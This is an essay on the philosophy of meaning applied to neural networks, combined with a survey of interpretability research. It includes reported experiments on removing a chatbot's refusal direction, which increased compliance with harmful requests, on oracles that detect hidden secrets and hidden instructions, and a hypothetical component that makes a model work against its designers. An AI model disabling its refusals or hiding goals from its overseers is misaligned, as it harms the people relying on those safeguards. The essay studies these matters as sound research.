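If training does give internal states functions, the next step is to work out what training selects for. Skeptics have argued that language models don't represent the world because their training only teaches them to predict words, an argument that Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein reject in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). But a chatbot usually goes through at least two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. In fine-tuning with human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores become the reward used to adjust the model.

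Iwan Williams applies Shea's theory to these two stages. He imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained earlier still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is a failure if the model's task is to name capitals, but a success if its task is to predict what people write, because people are still writing "Warsaw". On Shea's theory, the training history determines which task it has. The pre-training loss for a token $t$ after a context $c$ is $-\ln p(t \mid c)$, which depends only on the text, so predicting a common falsehood lowers the loss just as well as predicting a common truth. Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of producing probable text. Human raters, by contrast, mark an answer down *because* it is false or incoherent, so fine-tuning can give a model the task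 of getting things right.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, goes further and concludes that the features of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together). Fintan Mallory uses Millikan's theory to reach a related conclusion in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*. He argues that word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model, describe the contexts in which words appear.

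Williams notes, though, that the task of a whole system doesn't settle what its parts represent. A model might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. To continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the right answer and then adjust it. Williams discusses an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) extracted the vector that a model adds to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the model processed other countries. "China" then led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases the vector had no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses a relation between countries and capitals, but it might be using only the relation between words such as "China" and "Beijing".

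Williams proposes a test of whether a model's features represent geography or patterns in text. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney, and Nigeria with Lagos, more often than with the actual capitals, so the pattern in the text differs from the pattern on the map. An experimenter could shift a model's activations towards each pattern separately and see which shift improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues (2023) have done about half of this. They pushed two models' activations away from a city's true coordinates, and the models became markedly worse at naming its country. They did not test the textual pattern. They also scored the answers against real geography, which Williams thinks is the wrong standard for models with no fine-tuning, because those models succeed by predicting likely text. The experimenter can make the shifts using only the weights and activations, but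 she needs the training history to know what counts as an improvement. Until someone runs the full comparison, the form of the loss is not enough to establish that pre-trained features represent *only* co-occurrence statistics.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models fine-tuned with human feedback have the right causal and historical relations to the world for their internal states to be about it, even without a camera or a body. They also allow that pre-training can sometimes be enough, when the text contains a hidden task whose standard for success lies outside language. Records of chess games might be an example, since the next move has to be legal in the current position. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes instead that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human *beliefs*, as people express them in text and in their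 ratings. The paper does not take this to prevent a model from understanding things, because it denies that understanding requires states directed at the world.

Where raters are wrong, the conference paper has the stronger argument. A rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward "Sydney". Williams asked what happens in pre-training when the text differs from the truth, and the answer for fine-tuning is similar, because the reward follows the rater. But this reasoning has no obvious stopping point. The rater's belief affects the update only through the rating, and the rating affects it only through the second network's score, so we could equally conclude that the model represents scores. This is the distality problem again, and a similar argument would lead us to say that a frog's internal state represents *whatever reaches the stomach* rather than *food*.

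It is more reasonable to ask what explains the pattern of ratings across all of training. Raters mostly agree that Paris is the capital of France because it is, and those who are unsure can look it up. The truth explains much less of the pattern on matters of taste, or where a confident tone impresses people more than accuracy does. If this approach is right, fine-tuning could give one model states that represent the world on some subjects and people's opinions on others. Some later training replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as running a program against a set of tests. Individual rewards then don't depend on what a person believes, but a program can pass the tests and still be incorrect.

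Florin Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects to the whole approach. He argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. Training selects a language model for acceptable language, and the model borrows its resulting link to the world from human raters. The contrast with frogs is fair, but a child who learns "whale" from books and adults' corrections borrows her link to whales in much the same way, and few people would deny that she has thoughts about whales. This suggests that borrowing alone isn't the problem, though it doesn't prove that a language model's borrowed link is good enough, because the child also has eyes and other concepts to build on.

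A model's words may refer more easily than its internal states do. Steffen Koch argues that Kripke's chains of speakers extend to language models, which inherit the reference of names from their training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* replies that training doesn't use the text in the right way. Training treats people's posts as data about word sequences, and someone who counts the "and"s in philosophy books doesn't thereby inherit the reference of the philosophers' words. The paper instead bases reference on the designers' intentions. When a bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one particular customer, though no employee has him in mind. The paper agrees with Koch that a model's words have meaning only because people wrote its training text for a purpose, and that an accidental duplicate of the model would state no truths.

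### Copies, retraining, distillation, edits and merges

Philosophers developed teleosemantics with organisms in mind. Engineers copy, retrain, edit and average networks, and these operations have only loose parallels in biology. The theory handles some of them much better than others.

Copying is the easiest case. In Neander's account, a lineage connects ancestors and descendants through whatever mechanism produces inheritance, and copying a file is an almost perfect mechanism of this kind. A copy of the farm's perceptron therefore keeps the content *ripe berry*, even when it is used in the toy factory.

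Continued training raises the question of how much of the past determines what a state represents. Penguins' flippers descend from limbs that evolved for flight, but flippers are not for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith handle such cases by basing function on recent selection. If the factory keeps training its copy on beads, using gradient descent and weight decay, the bead labels will soon be what keeps the weights from decaying. The content should then change from *ripe berry* to *red bead*, perhaps while the weights hardly move. The theory doesn't specify when this change happens, though it also doesn't specify when the penguins' limbs stopped being for flight.

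Fine-tuning a large model is more complicated because it doesn't affect every feature equally. In the chain rule above, the update to $w$ is zero whenever $x$ is zero, so examples that never activate a feature's inputs don't change it. Peter Schwartz has suggested that a biological trait can keep its function through a period without variation if it is still useful. By analogy, a feature that fine-tuning doesn't change would keep whatever content pre-training gave it. If *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is right about both pre-training and fine-tuning, a chatbot could then contain some features about human beliefs and others that are still about word statistics.

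In distillation, an engineer trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher's probability $q$ replaces the caption's $y$ in the error term, so the error becomes $p - q$. Suppose the teacher calls cows at night horses. When the teacher learned from captions, each such answer raised its loss, which is why we could call it a mistake. But the student's loss rises if it correctly answers "cow". Judged by the student's own training, its feature seems to mean *whatever the teacher calls a horse*, so applying it to the cow is correct. A defender of inherited content could answer that the student is more like a pupil who has picked up a teacher's mistake. That comparison fits the student's outputs, which reproduce the teacher's, better than its internal features, which it developed on its own.

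In an edit, someone changes chosen weights without the usual training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, an engineer might alter a few weights so that the model answers "Kraków". The new values would have no history of success, like a helpful mutation in the first animal to have it. *Selection is Inescapable*, a blog post defending selection-based functions, reports that Dong and Piccinini use such mutations as an objection, because the mutations seem to have functions before selection has acted on them.

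Teleosemantics can still apply to the edit if content is combinatorial, meaning that complex states get their content from their parts. The Stanford encyclopedia discusses the desire to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns, which probably nobody has ever had. The desire has no history of its own, but it gets its content from concepts that do. If the engineer has only connected an old Poland feature to an old Kraków feature, the result can mean that Kraków is Poland's capital. If she has created a direction that the network never used before, then under teleosemantics it has no content until training or successful use supplies some.

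Merging is harder still. An engineer can combine two networks by averaging their weights, and if she does this with the farm's and the factory's perceptrons she gets

$$\tfrac12(1,-1) + \tfrac12(1,-1) = (1,-1).$$

The merged machine has the same weights as both of its parents, and it descends equally from training on berries and training on beads. Human inheritance doesn't help, because a child gets each stretch of DNA from one parent or the other, while every weight in the merged machine comes half from each. We could say that its positive score means *ripe berry or red bead*, but one of the main reasons for appealing to history was to avoid such either-or meanings. Or we could say, as Shea does of a newly formed Swampman, that it means nothing definite until someone uses the machine. Engineers often merge models that they fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network, so many features have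 a single origin and only the later changes conflict. Where the histories conflict, the theory may not assign a meaning, in which case an inspector who can't find one in the weights hasn't missed anything.

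## Theories of meaning that do without training history

The merged perceptron has two conflicting training histories, the one with lucky random weights has none, and a researcher who downloads a weights file may be unable to find out how the model was trained. Several philosophical theories of meaning would avoid these problems because they don't depend on history, or seem not to. But each needs another way to explain how a state can be wrong, and explaining this was the main attraction of appealing to history.

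### Narrow content

Chalmers offers three responses to externalism. An interpreter can add facts about the system's environment to her evidence, limit herself to narrow content, or mix the two, using environmental facts where she has them and a more neutral description where she doesn't. If she can't tell whether she is dealing with Oscar or his twin, she can report a belief that *the clear liquid around here* is wet, which fits both. Chalmers thinks such descriptions usually lose little explanatory power.

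The first response abandons weight inspection in the strict sense, and the third abandons it part of the time. Only narrow content could make the weights enough. Chalmers holds that every mental state has some, alongside its wide content. One way to define it is to take the function $C(W,H,E)$ from the argument about duplicates, hold the weights fixed and leave the other two places open:

$$N_W(H,E) = C(W,H,E)$$

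The narrow content $N_W$ is then a rule that assigns a wide content to each combination of history and environment. Oscar and his twin share a rule that yields H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. The perceptrons on the farm and in the factory also share a rule.

A rule of this kind is neither true nor false, so nothing counts as an error until someone specifies the surroundings. A description accounts for error better if it is specific enough. Suppose Oscar mistakes a glass of gin for water. The description *the clear liquid around here* also fits gin, so it can't explain his mistake. The description *the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here* doesn't fit gin, so it explains why Oscar is wrong, and why his twin would be wrong in the same situation, without requiring any knowledge of chemistry.

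Narrow content may be too thin to put into words. An inspector who reports *the clear liquid that fills the lakes* is using English words that many externalists think have wide content themselves, and she is entitled to use them only if she already knows which of the network's states mean *clear* and *lake*. She can replace those words with further descriptions, but these will eventually become circular or end at the network's inputs. In the second case, the horse feature means *whatever around here produces this pattern of pixels*, and even "around here" is hard to apply to a model that runs in several data centers and takes questions from everywhere. She could instead replace all the words at once and report only that there are some things related to one another in a certain pattern. In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman objected to a similar proposal by Bertrand Russell, arguing that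 such a claim is almost empty because any collection with enough members has relations that fit the pattern.

Narrow content is still useful despite this limit. If nobody disputes the labels on most of a chatbot's states, the inspector can use those labels to describe the few that are in doubt. A safety researcher who learned that a model has a belief about *whoever can read this conversation* would have most of what she wants, even if she couldn't tell who that is. But it isn't clear that the weights alone can supply the undisputed labels.

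### Structural correspondence

Another family of theories starts from the pattern of relations that remains when labels are removed. A street map represents a city partly because the lines on it relate to one another as the streets do. A rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, seems to contain something similar. Each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in one location, and cells for neighboring locations excite each other strongly, so their connections mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

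Structural correspondence appeals to philosophers who study language models because it might not require contact with the things represented. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable, learns the statistical patterns in two people's messages and uses them to impersonate one of them. They argue that the octopus can't know what "coconut" refers to because it has never encountered one. A defender of structural correspondence can reply that the octopus may have built an internal structure that mirrors how coconuts relate to other things.

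Researchers have found structures like this in language models. Iwan Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues recorded the activations that color words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" produced in three models trained on text. The similarities among the activations matched the similarities among the colors themselves, to a modest but statistically significant degree. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in other models' activations along which events are arranged roughly by date.

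However, matches of this kind are easy to find. The order of four events along a direction may match the order of their dates, but it also matches the order of any four people of different heights, from shortest to tallest. A thousand events would match a thousand such people just as well. One commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* gives the example of a mystery novel that happens to describe a real murder correctly. The novel isn't about that murder, because the match is a coincidence.

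Williams answers that a correspondence gives a state content only if the system exploits it. This requires the system's processing to respond to the relations among its inner states. Slight differences in hue among a person's neurons might mirror something outside the brain, but they don't meet this requirement because nothing in the brain responds to them. The correspondence must also help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances among states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances among some asteroids in another galaxy, but even if the brain uses the distances among its states, the asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. This second requirement also rules out correspondences that are byproducts. For example, if people use the words for similar colors in similar ways, a model that exploits only the statistics of color words will mirror the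 colors too, but only as a byproduct.

On this account, a map is wrong wherever its layout differs from the territory, which assumes that we already know which point on the map stands for which place. Suppose a model's activations put Leeds in France and Lyon in England. If the best overall match decides what each point means, we can remove the error by swapping the labels, so that the point we took for Leeds stands for Lyon and the other way round. To insist that the model has confused the two cities, we have to say that a point stands for Leeds because the word "Leeds" triggers it, and the account then depends partly on a causal theory.

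An inspector can use interventions to check whether later layers respond to the relations among internal states, but the weights don't show what counts as success. Williams takes that standard from the model's training, so his version of structural correspondence still uses history to choose among the many available matches.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, tries to define representation without requiring successful behavior. He proposes that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. Behavior is robust if it survives small changes in conditions, as when a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by whatever route is open. Yetman thinks that requiring success is too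 strict, because someone who always lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round still has a map of Toronto, even though she reliably gets lost.

None of Yetman's conditions mentions the past, but the first one brings in the present environment. He measures information as mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(R,z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

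Here $H(R)$ is the uncertainty about the state $R$, in bits, and $H(R \mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know whether $z$ is present. If half the items on the farm's conveyor belt are ripe berries and the perceptron sorts them all correctly, the sign of its score is as uncertain as a coin toss, so $H(R) = 1$. Knowing whether an item is a ripe berry removes all of that uncertainty, so the information is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. The toy factory has no berries, so knowing that no ripe berry is present leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the sign, and the information is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. The same weights therefore meet Yetman's first condition for *ripe berry* on the farm but not in the toy factory.

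The four conditions also leave the disjunction problem unsolved. A feature that carries information about horses also carries information about *horses or cows at night*, and it could meet all four conditions for both. This may not trouble Yetman, who argues only that language models represent something and is deliberately neutral about what.

### Deployment functions

If the standard of success has to come from outside the weights, it could come from the people who use a model now. Iwan Williams proposes this in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, presented in July 2026 at the annual conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP). An AI system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. If a company offers a chatbot for factual questions, the chatbot has the function of answering them,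 even if its training rewarded only next-token prediction. A component's deployment function is whatever it does that contributes to the whole system's function. If the horse feature helps the captioning network write correct captions by carrying information about horses, then carrying that information is the feature's function, and it represents horses.

Hurshman objects that engineers don't know what a network's components do. Williams answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Modern researchers traced this to minerals that form plate-like structures and resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and Williams argues that this was enough to give the minerals the function of forming the plates. This seems right, because a chemist who found a batch in which the plates had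 failed to form could reasonably call it defective, whatever its makers knew about minerals.

People use the captioning network to describe what is in a picture. When the horse feature activates on a cow at night, it fails to make its usual contribution to that job, and so it misrepresents the cow. Williams contrasts this with Robert Cummins's weaker notion of a "role function", which is just a part's causal contribution to some capacity of the whole. Under this weaker notion, a part that behaves oddly has a different role rather than a malfunction.

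The theory works well for the cases that were problems for history-based theories. The merged perceptron and the machine with random weights both mean *ripe berry* if a farmer uses them to sort berries. A direction that an engineer has just created has content as soon as it helps the model do what people want. But selling the farmer's machine to the toy factory would immediately change what its states mean, which is natural enough for a tool but would be strange to believe about a mind.

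Williams also argues that deployment functions fit the aims of interpretability better. Researchers want to predict how a model will fail, repair it and make it more useful, and he calls these concerns "largely ahistorical". This is mostly correct. Training history can help predict failures. For example, a researcher who learns that a network was trained on watermarked photographs will expect trouble when the watermark is missing. But she is using that history as evidence of how the network works now, which Williams can accept.

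Users' intentions, like training history, are not in the weights. They are usually easier to discover, since one can ask the users, but a popular chatbot has millions of users. One person wants facts about Poland, while another wants dialogue for a novel in which Kraków is the capital. The answer "Kraków" would be wrong for the first and correct for the second, though the same internal state might produce it in both cases. The theory could assign content separately for each use, but then a single state would have many contents. A harder case is a component whose only effect is to make a model work against its designers and users. It contributes to no deployment function, so the theory gives it no content, although safety researchers would want to know what it represents.

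Deployment functions also don't meet the original philosophical aim of finding a standard of error that belongs to the system itself. Williams explains a model's content through human intentions, which already have content of their own. Researchers haven't settled whether this is good enough. PhilEvents' *CFA* (2026), a call for abstracts for a Copenhagen workshop in November, lists as an open question whether a component gets its function from training history, from its causal role or from the intentions of designers and users.

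### Radical interpretation

Interpretivist theories look for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of a system's own behavior, whatever its users want from it. Donald Davidson set out this project in 1973 under the name "radical interpretation", and David Lewis restated it a year later. Lewis supposes that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and must work out from this his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behavior, but Lewis also allowed her to look inside Karl's head, which makes his version closer to interpretability.

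The interpreter relies on principles that connect belief, desire and action. Chalmers gives a rough one: a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. When a chess program moves its queen to f8, we can suppose that it wants to win and thinks the move will win, or that it wants to lose and thinks the move will lose. If the program usually wins, the second interpretation makes it wrong about the effects of nearly every move it plays, so the first is more sensible.

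On this approach, a system is in error when the best overall interpretation of it includes a false belief. Chalmers suggests that a language model has a false belief if it gives the same wrong answer however people word the question. If its answer changes with the wording, it may have no stable belief on the subject.

Sometimes two interpretations fit the behavior equally well, and more observation won't help. Consider a new machine on the farm that decides whether to accept each berry. On one interpretation, it starts out 80% confident that a berry is ripe, and it values accepting a ripe berry at $+1$ and an unripe one at $-3$. On another, it starts out 50% confident, with values of $+1.6$ and $-1.2$. Let $r$ be the probability of the machine's sensor readings if the berry is ripe, and $u$ their probability if it is unripe. A rational machine accepts the berry when the expected value is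 positive. Leaving out a positive factor that doesn't affect the sign, the two interpretations give

$$0.8r \times 1 - 0.2u \times 3 = 0.8r - 0.6u$$

$$0.5r \times 1.6 - 0.5u \times 1.2 = 0.8r - 0.6u$$

They agree about every berry that the machine could ever encounter, but they disagree about what it believes.

Lewis's interpreter can also inspect the machine's internals. If one component stores 0.8 and 0.2 and updates them when readings arrive, while another stores $+1$ and $-3$, the first interpretation describes the mechanism better. But if the machine stores only the two products, 0.8 and 0.6, nothing inside it favors either interpretation, and perhaps there is no fact about how confident it is. According to Chalmers, theories based on how a system uses its states often leave indeterminacies like this. Theories based on the information that states carry work well for perception but badly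 for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, so philosophers increasingly combine the two approaches.

Whether the weights would be enough depends on which facts the interpreter may use. The machine's behavior towards pairs of sensor readings follows from its weights, but its behavior towards berries also depends on berries being in front of it. For a neural network, Chalmers would allow the interpreter the weights, activations, inputs and outputs, history and any relevant facts about the environment. He also mentions a limit unrelated to externalism. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so if a system's beliefs sometimes depended on whether its computation stops, an interpreter with the complete file and a complete theory might still be unable to work them out.

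### Error as failed prediction

The commenter's suggestion that error is just bad prediction requires neither history nor users. We can make it more exact by defining an observer's surprise as $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability she gave to what happened. Someone who was 99% sure of seeing a brown coat, and gave spots the other 1%, has a surprise of 4.6 when the flashlight shows spots. Someone who gave even odds has a surprise of 0.7. Error therefore comes in degrees, and Swampman can be wrong as soon as he expects something that doesn't happen. The same commenter doubts that functions are the right standard for error, because people can mistake a comet for a star even if the difference never mattered to anyone's survival.

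If a state's content consists in what it leads the system to predict, the weights could be enough to settle that content, because they determine what the network predicts for any given input. Whether a prediction comes true depends on the world, but nobody should expect weight inspection to settle that. As another commenter points out, writing "The Riemann hypothesis is true" takes far less computation than finding out whether it is.

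This works only for states that make predictions, and what those states mean then depends on what the system predicts. The outputs of a language model with only pre-training are predictions of text, so a falsehood can be a good prediction if it is common. After fine-tuning, many of a chatbot's outputs, such as a poem or a recommendation, aren't predictions.

An inspector could test an inner feature by deleting it and checking whether the network's prediction improves. Suppose the captioning network gives the word "cow" a probability of 5% when the horse feature is active and 40% without it, and the photograph's real caption says "cow". Deleting the feature lowers the surprise from 3.0 to 0.9, so the feature was a mistake on this photograph. But the test gives the wrong result for a photograph of a real horse whose caption mentions only the sunset, because deleting the horse feature would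 probably improve that prediction too. The test finds features that make caption predictions worse, and such a feature may still correctly indicate which animal is in the photograph.

The test can also miss real mistakes. Another commenter notes that later parts of a network may correct for a cat detector that responds to raccoons. The detector would then never cause a bad prediction, so this theory couldn't count its response to a raccoon as an error.

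Another comment on the dialogue proposes that future selection, rather than past selection, gives a state its function. On this view, if your horse state responds to a cow at night, and stops responding to cows at night after a friend tells you "that was a cow", then the earlier response was a malfunction. For a network, this would make today's content depend on whether a company retrains the model next year, which is harder to find out than what data the model was trained on. It would also mean that a model whose weights never change again could never malfunction.

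### What each theory requires

Narrow content and failed prediction come closest to making the weights sufficient to settle what a state means, but the meanings they assign stay close to the network's inputs and outputs. Theories on which a state can mean something further away, such as *horse* or *ripe berry*, rely on facts that an inspector has to find outside the weights. The table includes causal theories, on which a state represents whatever normally triggers it, and teleosemantics.

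| Theory | The past | Present environment | Present users | Are the weights enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Only if "normally" refers to past conditions | Yes | No | No |
| Teleosemantic | Yes | No | No | No |
| Narrow content | No | No | No | Yes, if anyone can put the content into words |
| Structural correspondence that explains success | Yes, to say what counts as success | Yes | No | No |
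| Information that enables robust behavior | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deployment functions | No | Yes, to see what each component contributes | Yes | No |
| Radical interpretation | Where relevant | Yes | No | Only for behavior towards inputs, and some ties remain |
| Failed prediction | No | Only to check whether a prediction came true | No | Yes, for what the network predicts |

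## What interpretability methods take from outside the weights

In the argument from duplicates, an inspector's report was a function $f(W, X)$ of the weights $W$ and the inputs $X$ she tries. In practice, the report also depends on things she supplies, such as a list of correct answers or a second network that writes descriptions in English. If we call these $K$, her report is $f(W, X, K)$.

The extra term doesn't help her tell the duplicates apart. If she uses the same $K$ at the farm and the factory, she will give both perceptrons the same label. She could distinguish them only if $K$ included facts about what each machine learned from or what it now sorts, and it seldom does. The choice of $X$ and $K$ also creates a new problem, because two inspectors who choose differently can label the same state differently, even in the same network with the same history.

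### Labels from the most active examples

When researchers label a feature by the inputs that activate it most, the label depends on which inputs they search. For a direction $v$ and a collection $S$, the top example is

$$\underset{x \in S}{\arg\max}\; v \cdot h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$. If $S$ is a farm's photo archive, the top ten for the captioning network's horse feature may all be horses. If $S$ is a furniture catalogue, they may all be brown leather sofas.

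Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed with real data that what a neuron seems to represent can depend on which texts are used to examine it. They gave BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, about 625,000 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They then identified the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked what various songs mean. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets began with dates and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

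To find out how common this is, pairs of annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random draws. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random sets. The average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Randomly chosen directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 27 of 33 cases.

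The random directions help explain the result. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region are often neighbors, so they resemble one another whether or not the network uses that direction. However, for about 2% of the pairs of neurons and words that Bolukbasi and colleagues checked, far more than chance would produce, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the neuron's direction in all four collections.

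Even if the right collection of text is the one that shaped the neuron, as an externalist might say, that doesn't settle how to label neuron 221. BERT learned from Wikipedia and novels, which lead to different labels for this neuron. An inspector could look up the training data, or perhaps infer it from the weights, but still wouldn't know which of the two labels to use, or whether the neuron has any content that a short English phrase could express.

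*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes its examples from the Pile, a corpus that combines many smaller ones, to try to avoid the illusion. A pattern that appears in several of these corpora is less likely to be peculiar to one of them. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all come from one kind of text. A mixed corpus also contains very little material on some subjects, which matters more when researchers use it to decide what the features are.

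### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from the activations a network produces on some body of text. The choice of text affects both which directions become features and which examples researchers use to label them.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, measured the first effect. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same small chatbot, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with identical settings, 32,768 features each and 400 million tokens each. One autoencoder learned from the Pile and the other from conversations with chatbots. Kissane and colleagues then tested whether each had found a direction already known to control whether a chatbot refuses a request:

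$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}},$$

the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. A single feature from the chat autoencoder approximated $r$ better than a combination of 32 features from the Pile autoencoder. The chat autoencoder's main features were active just after a harmful request. Those from the Pile were harder to interpret, and one was often active on line breaks in text about chemistry. When Kissane and colleagues deleted the chat autoencoder's best refusal feature from the model, the chatbot complied with harmful requests slightly more often than when they deleted $r$ itself.

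They also trained autoencoders on the base model, before its chat training. The base-model autoencoder trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model autoencoder trained on the Pile. So at least for this direction, the result depended more on the choice of training text than on the choice of model. This was a preliminary experiment with one small model and one autoencoder per condition, and the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

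Kissane and colleagues suspected that the Pile autoencoder had missed refusal because harmful requests are rare in ordinary web text, and an autoencoder with a limited number of features does better by using them for common things. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on artificial activations, each made by adding together a few of 3,200 known directions. Some directions were common and others rare, as in real text. Three of the four types of autoencoder tested recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common ones. They still reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance, so an inspector without the list of true directions would have had little reason to suspect that so many were missing.

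### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A large autoencoder has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually give the job to a language model. The model reads the passages that most activate a feature and writes a short explanation. To score the explanation, a language model then reads passages with some words marked and judges from the explanation whether those words activate the feature.

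In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good automated interpretability score shows that a network has learned something. They fitted autoencoders to Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and to versions of those models with random weights. Some of these versions came from before training began, and others were made by replacing the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they replaced each word fed to the trained models with fresh random noise every time it appeared. They scored 100 features per autoencoder. In the larger models, the trained and random networks scored very similarly, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

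One feature from a random network responds to the letters "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A language model explained the feature as representing people or entities with authority over something. The random network has learned nothing, so that idea must have come from the language model.

A random network can have tidy features because it still treats the same word in much the same way each time. Suppose an input $x$ combines a few items out of many, so that $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list with mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are the items' directions. Multiplying by random weights $R$ gives

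$$Rx = (RD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same, and an autoencoder may be able to recover it. Real networks also have steps other than multiplication, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether these preserve the input's structure or add to it.

On a strict history-based theory, the states of these random networks mean nothing, like those of the perceptron whose random weights happened to be $(1,-1)$. A labelling method that gives them high scores can't establish that a state has content. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained networks, and they found a simple measurement that distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which the usual score does not. In trained networks, features in later layers respond to a wider variety of words, while in random networks most features still respond to only one word or a few. They also mention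 a 2024 study of networks that had learned from records of chess games, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues later kept the network trained and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, the feature directions were random and fixed. In another, they started random but could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to learn quite a lot, so "random" is slightly misleading for that version. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on an intervention test that uses features to change specific facts in the model's answers. If two very different sets of features do equally well on every standard test, those tests can't show which set the network uses.

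### Decoders that answer in English

Researchers have recently tried to skip the separate labelling step by training a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, do this with a copy of the model under inspection. The prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, they add an activation $v$ from the inspected model to the copy's own activation $h$, after scaling $v$ to the same length:

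$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The copy, or oracle, then answers the question in ordinary English. It learns to do this from about a million examples. These consist of questions about instructions the inspected model has received, yes-or-no questions (such as whether a film review is positive), and requests for the words just before or after the activations.

The oracles' answers can include information that does not appear in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models trained to play the game Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best previous interpretability method, although it had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret. On another test, with models that follow hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%.

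An oracle also seems to solve a problem with lists of features. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing either *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. An oracle can answer with a complete sentence, but the grammar and vocabulary of that sentence come from the oracle's own training. If it answers "no horse" when it receives the activations for a cow at night, the inspected network may distinguish the two animals, or the oracle may have learned a distinction that the network never uses.

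Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, show that an oracle's own training can strongly affect what it reports. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with five different secret words, then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each version. Surprisingly, the oracle trained on the "moon" model was worse at finding "moon" than oracles trained on other models. In the setting with the clearest results, an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret, named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on models with the same secret only 35%. Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it.

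A likely explanation is that every activation the "moon" oracle learned from contained traces of "moon", whatever the question, and the oracle learned to ignore them because answering "moon" would nearly always have raised the loss. Whatever the reason, the three kinds of oracle gave different reports on activations from the same models. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, and all the oracles did worse on those models.

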